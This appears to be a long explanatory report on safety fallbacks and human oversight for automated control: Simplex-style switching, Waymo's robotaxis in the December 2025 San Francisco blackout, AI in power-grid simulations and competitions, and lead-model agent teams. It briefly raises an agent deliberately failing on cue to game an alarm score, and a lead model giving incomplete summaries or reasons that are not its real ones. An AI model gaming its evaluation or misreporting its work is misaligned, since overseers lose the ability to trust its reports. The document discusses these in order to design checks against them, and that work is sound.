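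The switching rule is based on about 1.2 million simulations of the backup. In the region where the backup reliably recovered, the robot stayed within 0.681 metres of the path and settled within 12.45 seconds. The rule allows a small margin for the robot's movement between checks and keeps the backup in control for the full 12.45 seconds each time it takes over. Several controllers were then tested 30 times each on a track with square corners.

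| Controller | Average speed | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
| Backup alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |
| Both, under Simplex | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |
| Regulated Pure Pursuit | 0.949 m/s | 0.734 m |

Simplex kept the robot on the pavement, which the neural network alone did not. But the combined system was no faster than the backup by itself and strayed further from the path, probably largely because of the long wait before the neural network gets control back. At 0.5 m/s the robot covers about six metres during that wait, and the straight stretches were only 7.5 to 10 metres long. On a gently curving track, the neural network rarely needed correction, and the combined system was about 9 percent faster than the backup.

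Regulated Pure Pursuit, in the last row of the table, is a conventional method that slows down for bends. It was faster than the neural network and stayed within the limit. It is therefore worth checking whether a better conventional controller would do before adding safety machinery to an opaque one. Jäger and colleagues note that their backup could probably be improved along these lines. A stronger backup would also let the neural network stay in control for longer.

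### From neural networks to foundation models

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two physical systems controlled by neural networks, a balancing pendulum and a wheeled rover. They put the neural network and the safety software on the same chip but in separate compartments, so that a crash or a cyberattack in one would not spread to the other. Only the safety compartment could operate the motors. If the network's output came late, the safety software could treat this as a fault and switch to the backup. Late outputs were a concern on the pendulum, because the slowest took almost all of the four milliseconds available.

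The rover drove through a corridor and had to slow down in two steps as it neared an obstacle, then stop. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of it, the rover triggered the stop within a tenth of a second. The team also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands, and the speed limits kept the rover from crashing. A person had to acknowledge each full stop before the network could drive again, so a company with many rovers would need enough people to do this.

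Practical constraints weakened both systems. A proper guarantee for the pendulum would have required predicting its state one step ahead, as in the braking example. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out because the timing was tight, and they report that the problem it guards against never occurred in their experiments. On the rover, they made the side safety zones smaller because wider ones would have caused constant false alarms in a two-metre corridor. Both choices are reasonable for a laboratory, but they show how a few sensible compromises can leave a product without the formal guarantee its design had.

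*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Simplex with foundation models, the large general-purpose models that can interpret language and images. The paper is a research agenda and contains no experiments. Its main idea is that the model can propose any action but can act only while a monitor confirms that the conditions for safe operation hold. The system blocks or changes a single action if the problem is small, and switches to a verified backup if it is serious. The backup doesn't have to do the same job as the model, so a delivery drone's backup might only hover or abort the flight.

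The monitor is the difficult part. A rover's safety software can measure the distance to a wall with a laser, but a drone looking for a safe landing site needs a neural network to recognise people. Its monitor then depends on the same kind of opaque software that it is supposed to check. Zheng and colleagues propose that each component pass on its uncertainty along with its output, and that the system become more cautious as uncertainty rises. They also point out that a threshold chosen by testing provides evidence but no guarantee. Planners that work in language may not even have a physical state to simulate.

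### Where the guarantee stops

Every Simplex guarantee depends on a model of the world and can fail if that model is wrong. Suppose the road in the braking example is wet, so the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s² when the decision module assumes 5 m/s². In the worst case, a vehicle that keeps to the 17.35-metre rule hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. Engineers can plan for a wet road at all times, but then the vehicle needs 25.4 metres even when the road is dry. Mehmood and colleagues' method can allow for a range of disturbances in a similar way. But the robots' possible positions spread out more as the plan gets longer, so the module has to reject more good plans.

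Extensive testing doesn't remove the problem. When Jäger and colleagues put a badly trained neural network under Simplex, the robot strayed 0.936 metres from its path, although their 1.2 million simulations had predicted at most 0.681. The simulations had used random paths without corners as sharp as those on the test track. The robot stayed within its one-metre limit by only about six centimetres.

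Faulty sensors can do the same damage. If the distance sensor reads two metres too far, the vehicle in the example hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s even if everything else works. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the full state of the system. On the rover that Nesti and colleagues built, the same laser scanner supplied distances to the neural network, the safety monitor and the backup, so a fault in it could mislead all three. Separate software compartments do not protect against bad data that enters both.

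Some harms are also hard to describe as a set of unsafe states. A computer can check for an unsafe state such as two robots being less than 1.7 units apart. But if a coordinator of delivery vans serves the same neighbourhood last every day, the harm is in the pattern, and no single moment is unsafe. Engineers can sometimes deal with this by adding a record to the state, such as how late each neighbourhood's parcels have been this month, and setting a limit on it. But someone has to think of the harm first, and listing the limits was hard enough for a cooling plant. Zheng and colleagues note that an instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" means little to a machine until someone has spelled out the context.

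The hardest cases are tasks with no safe state to return to. A car can pull over, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest that an aircraft can circle and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. But an aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low, so the theorem's guarantee of safety "forever" lasts an hour or two in practice. Phan and colleagues also tested their design on a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with Type 1 diabetes. Its backup can only turn the pump off, because insulin can't be removed once it is in the body. This protects the patient from dangerously low blood sugar, but someone with Type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long, so the patient stays safe only if someone fixes the problem in time.

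Coordinators often have the same problem. Stopping forty warehouse robots prevents collisions, but an AI system that dispatches ambulances can't stop, because people will keep calling. If human dispatchers are the backup, a recoverable state is one in which they can handle both the waiting calls and new ones. Suppose they can handle 40 calls an hour and the AI system normally handles 120. Then the service is in an unrecoverable state all through a normal day, and no switching rule can help, however early the switch happens. The service would have to employ more dispatchers or decide beforehand which calls can wait.

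## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Robotaxis belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes. Many were waiting for a human worker to confirm that they could go.

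Each robotaxi drives separately, so no central planner sent the whole fleet the wrong way. But every car had the same fallback, a team of people who answer requests for help, and the team couldn't help so many cars at once.

### How a car asks for confirmation

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The car then waits until a worker has dealt with the request, which usually takes little time. Waymo (2026) explained this arrangement in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry paying passengers.

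Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, says the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so they could often handle a dark junction. The trouble came from the number of requests that reached the remote team at once.

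### Two accounts of the same afternoon

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's side. SFMTA filed it for itself and for the city's fire, police and emergency management departments.

| Time | Waymo's account | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| About noon | First signals go dark; cars have no notable problems with them | |
| 2:20 PM | | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
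| About 3 PM | Cars begin returning to the depot because Waymo's own facilities have lost power | Emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal | |
| 5:14 PM | | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 PM | | Dispatchers report a Waymo car blocking the way to another fire |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars | |
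| 6 to 8 PM | | Reports of blocked streets reach their peak |

The city's records show problems almost three hours before the surge Waymo described, but the car at the substation might have stopped for a reason other than a dark signal.

City staff identified 42 separate incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. The city thinks the count is too low because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also acknowledges that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

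Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo apologised at a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors in March 2026 and blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests from its cars, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). The hotline was supposed to help when a car was stuck, but it was overloaded when the cars most needed moving. It had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls in one afternoon without getting an effective response.

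### 829 cars and 1,593 stops

SFCTA reported in its summary of the hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars. Waymo reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. That is about 1.9 stops per car on average, although some cars may have stopped many times and others not at all. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts Waymo's entire Bay Area fleet at more than 800 cars, which also makes 1,500 stalled cars implausible.

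In over 96 percent of the stops, the car later drove on by itself. In the rest, about 60, somebody came to move the car, which fits the city's count of at least 63 retrievals. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city recorded at least four.

The 96 percent figure is a poor measure of the disruption because it counts a car that drives on after three minutes the same as one that drives on after forty. The total of 1,593 is also rough. Waymo says it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. But the total leaves out every stop under two minutes, and the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, points out that much shorter stops can cause long queues when the lights are out.

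### Why the remote team fell behind

Waymo has not published the size of its remote team or the number of requests, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 20 workers can each clear 60 requests an hour, or 1,200 in total. On a normal day the cars make 600 requests an hour, and the workers are idle half the time. A blackout raises requests to 1,500 an hour.

The team clears 20 requests a minute. Eight minutes into the surge, a car making a new request waits two minutes, long enough to count as a stop in California's statistics. After one hour, the team is 300 requests behind and the wait is 15 minutes. After two hours, the backlog is 600 and the wait is half an hour, even if no worker has slowed down from fatigue.

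The delays also outlast the surge. If the surge lasts two hours and requests then drop back to 600 an hour, the team needs another hour to clear the backlog. This may partly explain why the city received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended service, although the cars also had to get past dark signals on their way back.

Staffing for average demand works when cars request help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked van or a fallen branch. If 750 cars each average 0.8 requests an hour, the total is about 600. Chance alone would almost never push it above 700, so a team that can handle 1,200 seems more than large enough. In a blackout, however, all the cars can request help for the same reason. If each sends two requests in an hour, the total is 1,500, which is more than the team can handle.

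A larger fleet makes this problem harder to notice. When the number of cars doubles, random variation in requests shrinks relative to the total, so the company seems to need less spare capacity per car. But a blackout still multiplies requests by two and a half. Years of short waiting times on ordinary days are therefore poor evidence that the team could cope with an emergency.

The real queue might have been worse than the example because stopped cars block other cars. Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others. Answering a request from the third car in a line achieves nothing while the first is still waiting. Smith suspected that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests had made the delays longer than a shortage of workers alone would have. He wrote this before Waymo had explained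 the backlog, and Waymo hasn't confirmed it. But his broader point, that some central coordination would have helped, is persuasive. If the company treats each car as independent, nobody is responsible for working out which car has to move first to clear a jam.

### When stopping is not safe

Stopping is a sensible response for one car that is unsure about a junction, and Black-Box Simplex also accepts standing still as a safe end to a plan. But the car can't stay in the middle of the junction, because eventually an ambulance will need to get through. A safety rule that checks only for collisions would miss this problem, since the stopped car hits nobody.

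When an automated vehicle can't continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. He also thinks that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation, in which a person has to be ready to take over.

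Pulling over is a better fallback, and Waymo told its fleet to do this after suspending service. But a car may have to cross the intersection where the traffic lights are out before it reaches a free space, so it needs some ability to proceed without help.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued in a San Francisco Chronicle report republished as Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to go without human confirmation. Allowing this would remove the queue, but also the check on a car that has misread the junction. The Taxi Workers Alliance quotes an online observer who said that Waymo cars were running through intersections that evening, which is weak evidence of the kind of mistake that confirmation is meant to prevent.

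Cars that rely on remote workers also rely on the phone network. Smith points out that if the blackout had cut off all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any help. An earthquake could therefore increase the number of requests for help while preventing workers from answering them.

### When Waymo should have suspended service

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems.

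Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge began and almost six hours after the first signals went dark. Stopping at noon would have been premature, since by Waymo's account the cars were handling the conditions and people needed transport. The case for stopping at 3 PM is stronger, because by then Waymo's own facilities had lost power, a good sign that the outage was large, and the company was already recalling some cars. At 4 PM the company told the Chronicle that it was still operating and monitoring the situation.

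Suspending service only stops new trips. Cars already on the street still have to finish their trips and find somewhere to park, and they may need remote help to do so. An operator therefore has to suspend service while its remote team still has enough capacity to bring the fleet in.

### Waymo's fixes and what it kept private

Waymo says it has made two changes that directly address the shared cause. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, so staff can act sooner. In the invented example, only 25 requests would be waiting if the alert went off after five minutes. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. If this halved the requests in the example to 750 an hour, the same 20 workers could handle them easily.

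Marking a region makes sense because the cars all need nearly the same decision, and one person can make it for all of them. But a wrong decision then affects every car in the region, whereas a worker who wrongly approves one crossing affects only one car. Waymo also told the March hearing that it had trained more hotline staff and introduced a system for prioritising problems.

Outsiders can't tell whether these changes are enough. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a CPUC conference on January 9, Waymo would not publicly say how many cars had stalled. It released the totals three weeks later, but not the number of requests or the response times. At the March hearing, it declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it has per car, or when it would increase its capacity. With those numbers, the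 city could repeat the queue calculation for a larger fleet or a longer blackout.

### What regulators did in 2026

Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also calls for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure, in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). San Francisco asked the CPUC to require emergency plans scaled to each fleet's size, and joint exercises to test them. In its answers to the CPUC, Waymo said the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules needed to address.

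California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether self-driving cars may use public roads, adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can electronically order cars out of an area. According to the trade publication CDLLife, companies must also provide access to manual override systems, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it. The 30-second rule would have helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, but it doesn't cover requests from the cars.

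The emergency-response provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert. Three days later, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock around the city's Fourth of July fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that manual overrides for first responders reportedly "did not work as designed". He asked the state for a working override system and proof that the cars can handle large incidents. Overrides will matter even more for future vehicles without steering wheels, because firefighters can't drive them away.

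The CPUC has done less about the blackout itself. Its staff asked Waymo in May how it protects riders during major disruptions, then approved Waymo's expansion to more of California in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected that robotaxis could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco blackout. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rules this objection out of scope and leaves road safety to the DMV. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, covers matters such as airports and permit reinstatement, but not blackouts or the staffing of remote teams.

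In November, the DMV banned driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the ban to cars repeatedly entering active construction zones, a separate problem from the blackout. A week after the ban took effect, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets.

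## AI in the running of power grids: two sets of simulations

One failure on a power grid can black out a region within minutes, so researchers mostly test AI control of grids in simulation. Two sets of simulations bear on oversight and fallback. In the first, a growing share of the companies on a grid use AI. In the second, an AI system runs the grid and has to warn a human operator before it fails.

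A grid operator is the organisation that runs the high-voltage network. According to Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, the operator's control room has to keep every line below the load at which it overheats, keep voltage within a safe range, and match generation to demand. The control room can't send power down a line of its choice, because electricity spreads over all the available routes. When a line disconnects, the power it carried moves to the other lines and may overload them.

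Suppose three identical lines carry 240 megawatts to a city, and each can safely carry 100. Each carries 80, so nothing looks wrong. If someone switches one line off, the other two carry 120 each. Unless someone reduces their load in time, one disconnects automatically, the last line fails under the full 240, and the city loses power even though neither line was damaged beforehand. Grid operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. Under this rule, the three lines may carry at most 200 megawatts in total.

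To relieve an overloaded line, the control room can pay power stations to change their output. It can also switch lines or regroup the connections inside a substation, which costs almost nothing. AI is attractive here mainly because even a grid with 36 substations allows about 65,000 switching and regrouping actions, far too many for a person to compare during an emergency.

### RAND's simulations of companies with AI

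RAND, an American research organisation, wrote in a summary for general readers that it had run thousands of simulations of a working power grid. The summary said that performance slipped as more grid operators used AI, and that those without AI "struggled to make sense" of the others' unexpected moves. The underlying working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), uses a much simpler model than the summary suggests, and does not simulate control-room staff interpreting anything.

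The players in the model are power producers, which decide how much to generate, and load aggregators, which decide how much electricity to take for their customers. Each player earns its profit minus a large penalty for any mismatch between total generation and total consumption. Each turn, the program picks one player at random, which may change its amount unless a simulated network fault has cut it off. The player usually chooses the most profitable option but sometimes a worse one. Tapia and colleagues combine all the benefits and costs, including the penalty, into one welfare score for the grid.

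"AI capability" meant one of four advantages:

- More options: players with AI could choose any amount, while the others could only choose amounts close to their current one.
- More turns: the program picked players with AI more often.
- A better connection: network faults hit players with AI half as often.
- Better choices: players with AI were more likely to pick the most profitable option.

The team tested the advantages one at a time, with 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 AI players on each side, and with AI on one side only. It ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 turns per run, for a total of about 1,400 runs, plus a baseline and some additional checks. None of the players was a trained AI model.

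Only the wider choice of options did harm. With a few AI players, the welfare score settled at about −15,000, close to the best possible value of around zero. As the number of AI players increased, more runs fell towards −4.5 million. In the baseline runs, which gave all players the same abilities, the grid never recovered once it had reached this level. The paper says in one place that the decline begins at three AI players per side and in another that it begins at six, although both passages describe the same graph. When every player was limited to small changes, the grid was stable but the score reached only about −970,000. A few players with more options therefore improved the score a great deal, as long as most of the others were limited to small changes.

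A longer list of options can do harm because it contains more bad ones. Suppose each bad option is 1/500 as likely as the best. A player with two bad options on its list picks one about 0.4 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for a player with 100. The mistakes are also larger. If a producer suddenly cuts 300 megawatts and the others can each change by only 10 megawatts per turn, the grid needs at least 30 turns to recover. A cautious player's mistakes are small enough for the next player to correct, so Tapia and colleagues describe the players without AI as a buffer.

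The simulations therefore do not test the effects of opacity. Players without AI never try to understand the others' moves, so a cut of 300 megawatts would do the same damage even if it were fully explained. The AI players also had more options than the rest but were no better at choosing among them, because the team tested better choices separately. A real AI system with more options might also make fewer bad choices, and the two effects could cancel out.

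A simulation like this can show that it is possible for a grid to work well with a few AI players and badly with many. If real grids behave this way, successful early trials would be weak evidence about widespread use. But the simulation can't show what share of AI users would cause trouble on a real grid. It doesn't model overloaded power lines or cascading failures, and its central operator only tells players when to move, whereas a real control room can order several power stations to act together. Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on, and they call their own findings suggestive. The paper has not been through formal peer review.

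The paper recommends human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, or keeping AI out of critical positions. The simulations don't test oversight, since the model has no overseer. They better support the paper's proposal to limit the range of actions an AI system can take, as Google did with its cooling controller.

### An AI agent that has to ask for help

RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019. Entrants submit a program, called an agent, that controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The aim is to build assistants for human operators rather than a fully autonomous system, according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), a review of the 2020 competitions.

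The 2021 edition tested whether an agent could tell when it was about to fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the design and results. Each agent had to run a grid with 36 substations through 24 separate simulated weeks. About once a day, an opponent program disconnected a line for two to eight hours. A line that stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnected automatically. A week ended in failure as soon as any customers lost power.

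The agent could raise an alarm at any time and had to identify which of three areas of the grid was in danger. To stop it from raising alarms constantly, the organisers gave it an attention budget, representing a human operator's time and concentration. Each alarm used one point. The agent could hold at most three points and regained 1.5 a day, so an agent with no points left had to wait 16 hours to raise another alarm.

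An alarm counted only if it came between 60 and 10 minutes before the failure. The organisers considered 35 minutes ideal, because an operator needs time to study the problem. According to the paper, an alarm t minutes before the failure earned

100 × (1 − |35 − t|/25)

points, multiplied by 0.67 if it named the wrong area. A failure without a valid alarm cost 200 points, and a week without failure earned 100 whether or not the agent had raised alarms. An agent that got through 16 weeks and failed in the other eight without warning would therefore score zero for its alarms. The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

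### What the best agents managed

| | Winner | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without failure | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with less than one point left | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner ran the grid for about 130 simulated days in total, so it must have raised roughly 80 alarms, or 16 for every failure it correctly announced. The other alarms weren't necessarily mistakes, because the agent may have solved the problem afterwards. But each one would have taken an operator away from other work.

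The agents were worse at locating the danger. Eight of the nine valid alarms appear to have named the wrong area. This is an inference from the individual scores in the paper, which don't fit the printed formula but fit exactly with eight wrong areas and a squared timing error. Random guesses among three areas would have been right about three times out of nine. An operator who trusted these alarms would usually have started by studying the wrong part of the grid.

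Some of the good timing was also luck. In two of the weeks, both agents sent their last alarm at about the right moment, but they then ran out of points and would probably have sent more alarms otherwise. Marot and colleagues write that the agents "luckily" ran out at the right time. In another week, the second-placed agent used its last point 75 minutes before the failure, which was too early to count. Marot and colleagues conclude that neither agent is trustworthy enough yet.

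They also checked whether any agent had failed on purpose. An agent that has just raised an alarm could let the grid collapse when predicted, to avoid the risk of a later failure without warning. They found no sign of this, but anyone who rewards an AI system for predicting its own failures should check for it.

### When the agent misjudges its own situation

An agent that misjudges the state of the grid may also fail to detect that it needs help. The winning agent used a neural network to predict how switching actions would change the load on each line, then tested the most promising sequences in a simulator. It raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that relieved the overload, so if it wrongly predicted that a sequence would work, it would proceed without warning anyone. The simulator caught some of these errors, but it could not predict which line would fail next. This is a common-mode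 failure, because the same wrong prediction causes both the bad action and the missing alarm.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that failures get harder to warn of as the agent gets better at running the grid. The team attached a simple alarm to two agents and tested each in 24 simulated months, all of which ended in failure. The alarm went off when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings of 14 of the 24 failures when the agent did nothing, but only 10 when the agent used simulations to choose good actions. An overload almost always leads to failure if nobody acts, but a capable agent solves many overloads, so the alarm wasted some of its limited number of warnings on problems that the agent then fixed. The remaining failures had more complicated causes.

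The team then had the alarm simulate the loss of each vulnerable line in advance. Valid warnings rose from 14 to 21 for the agent that did nothing, but only from 10 to 13 for the capable one. Separate checks like this are useful because they don't depend on the agent's assessment of its own performance, but this one still missed almost half of the capable agent's failures.

Some failures also happen too quickly for a useful warning. In several of the weeks that the two best agents failed, the grid collapsed soon after the opponent disconnected an important line, and the alarm came only 10 minutes before the collapse. A fallback therefore has to work without the AI system's warning. The Simplex architecture's switching rules do this by checking the machine's state directly, although nobody has proved such a rule for a whole national grid.

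The competition didn't test the handover. No people took part as operators, and the simulation ended when the agent failed, so nobody knows how often a person with 35 minutes' notice would have saved the grid. An operator who has been doing other work would first need time to build up a picture of the system, as Bainbridge described, and would have little left to find a solution, especially if the alarm pointed to the wrong area.

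Alarms also wouldn't solve the problem in RAND's simulations. A producer's AI system that cuts output for profit has no reason to raise an alarm, and the damage appears elsewhere on the grid. Someone has to limit such a system from outside. A warning is more useful when the AI system is responsible for the whole grid and can detect that it has no good options left.

### The editions after 2021

The 2022 edition used a grid with 40 percent renewable energy and less than 3 percent fossil fuels. Wind and solar output varies with the weather, which makes the grid harder to control. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) explains that the organisers wanted this energy mix to match RTE's scenarios for a carbon-free France. The winner used a method derived from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, to plan several steps ahead. But the agents in second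 and third place used no machine learning. One searched through a list of 314 switching actions, and the other tried 1,000 random combinations of line switching and changes in power-station output. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the second-placed team had also tried learning agents but couldn't get better results with them.

The organisers repeated the competition in 2023, and both top teams combined a learning agent for switching with conventional optimisation for power-station output. Simple search is a promising fallback, because a program that tries a fixed list of actions in a simulator is much easier to check than a neural network and performed nearly as well on these grids. However, the simulations left out some of a real operator's work, because the software managed voltage and the balance between generation and demand.

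### What control rooms let AI decide in 2026

In grid control rooms, AI mostly gives advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning as giving its operators real-time insights and recommendations. National Grid, which supplies New York and Massachusetts, is working with Air Space Intelligence (2026), whose software compares millions of planning scenarios and recommends actions. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon's cloud-computing arm are using the laboratory's test control centre to try out tools that could help operators decide how to shut off power during wildfires.

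Much of the other work concerns planning, where a mistake can still be corrected before it reaches the grid. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are using machine learning to plan new connections to the grid. POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* quotes a scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory as saying that AI models can do connection studies for data centres in minutes instead of months or years.

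AI has come closest to daily operations in the review of outage requests, which power companies submit when they want to take equipment out of service. The software company OATI says that California's grid operator already uses its system of several AI agents in live operations. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* puts the workload at more than 700 new requests and about 40 hours of analysts' time a day, which is less than three and a half minutes per request. With so little time, an analyst could easily start approving whatever the software suggests, and a system meant to advise would in effect be making the decisions. A similar workload led Google to let its cooling controller act alone.

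AI already acts directly at the edges of the grid. RAND describes systems that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and others that move electricity use to cheaper hours. Each controls only a small amount of power, so its mistakes matter little. But if thousands respond to the same price at the same moment, control room operators see one large, sudden change in demand. The load aggregators in RAND's model come closest to this situation.

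Regulators don't yet know the full extent of these uses. On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their procedures for it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission is concerned about hallucinations, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", among other risks, and will assess whether the procedures are adequate. RAND had recommended that regulators require such reports. The order opens an inquiry and contains no finding that AI has caused an outage or that any utility's safeguards have failed.

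## Language models that direct other AI agents

The outage-review software that OATI sells to grid operators divides its work among several AI agents. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, for example to search files, run programs or send messages. Many teams of agents have a lead model, which divides the job and directs the others. Unlike the neural networks in a cooling plant, a lead model gives its instructions in ordinary language. An operator can read them, but the model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

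### How a lead model runs a job

Suppose a retailer wants to move one million customer accounts from an old database to a new one, and gives the job to a lead model with ten worker agents. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The lead model splits the goal into tasks, such as designing the new database, moving the accounts and checking the result.
2. It writes a brief for each worker, for example "move accounts 1 to 100,000 and merge duplicates".
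3. The workers do their tasks and send back short reports.
4. The lead model judges the reports. It accepts the work, asks for corrections or gives the task to another worker.
5. It decides what happens next, and at the end it writes a summary for the operator.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) names three places where people can check such a team: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the test that decides whether the job is finished. A mistake caught in the instructions does the least harm, because no account has moved yet. For the final test, the operator should use a measure that the lead model didn't choose, such as the number of accounts and the total of all balances in each database.

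The trigger for a human check also matters. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) shows the log of an agent that writes business emails and needs a person's approval "after email is generated". In the log, a language model decides whether this condition has been met, and if it were wrong, the request for approval might never appear. A fixed rule would be safer here, since an ordinary program can tell whether an email exists.

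### What the summary leaves out

If each of the ten workers leaves a 50-page record and the lead model writes a two-page summary, the summary is 0.4 percent as long as the records. Most of the omitted material is probably routine, but it could include a note that one worker skipped 312 accounts with unreadable addresses, and the operator could not tell from the summary that the note had been left out. Comparing the number of accounts in the two databases would reveal the gap immediately, whereas checking 1,000 accounts at random would find at least one of the 312 only about 27 percent of the time.

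*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest measurements. It reports how often agents failed to use information that the work had already established and that the next step required. The rate was 15.8 to 25.2 percent for single agents, 11.2 percent for teams of equals, and 8.3 percent for teams with a lead model. The paper describes the lead-model rate as a 66.8 percent reduction, which is roughly right relative to the highest single-agent rate, but the reduction is 47 percent relative to the lowest.

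A lead model therefore seems to help agents keep track of each other's findings. The figures don't measure what a person misses by reading only the final summary.

### One coordinator compared with other arrangements

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, team design and type of task. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every design had the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The team compared single agents with four kinds of team:

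- Centralised: a lead model directs the workers and checks their output.
- Decentralised: the agents debate as equals until they agree.
- Independent: the agents work alone, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- Hybrid: a lead model directs the workers, who can also message each other.

The table shows how the average success rate changed relative to a single agent on five of the six sets of tasks.

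| Task | Single agent's success | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

On the sixth set, which involved running a computer from the command line, the centralised teams did 19.2 percent worse than a single agent. Across all tests and team designs, teams scored an average of 0.3 percent lower than single agents.

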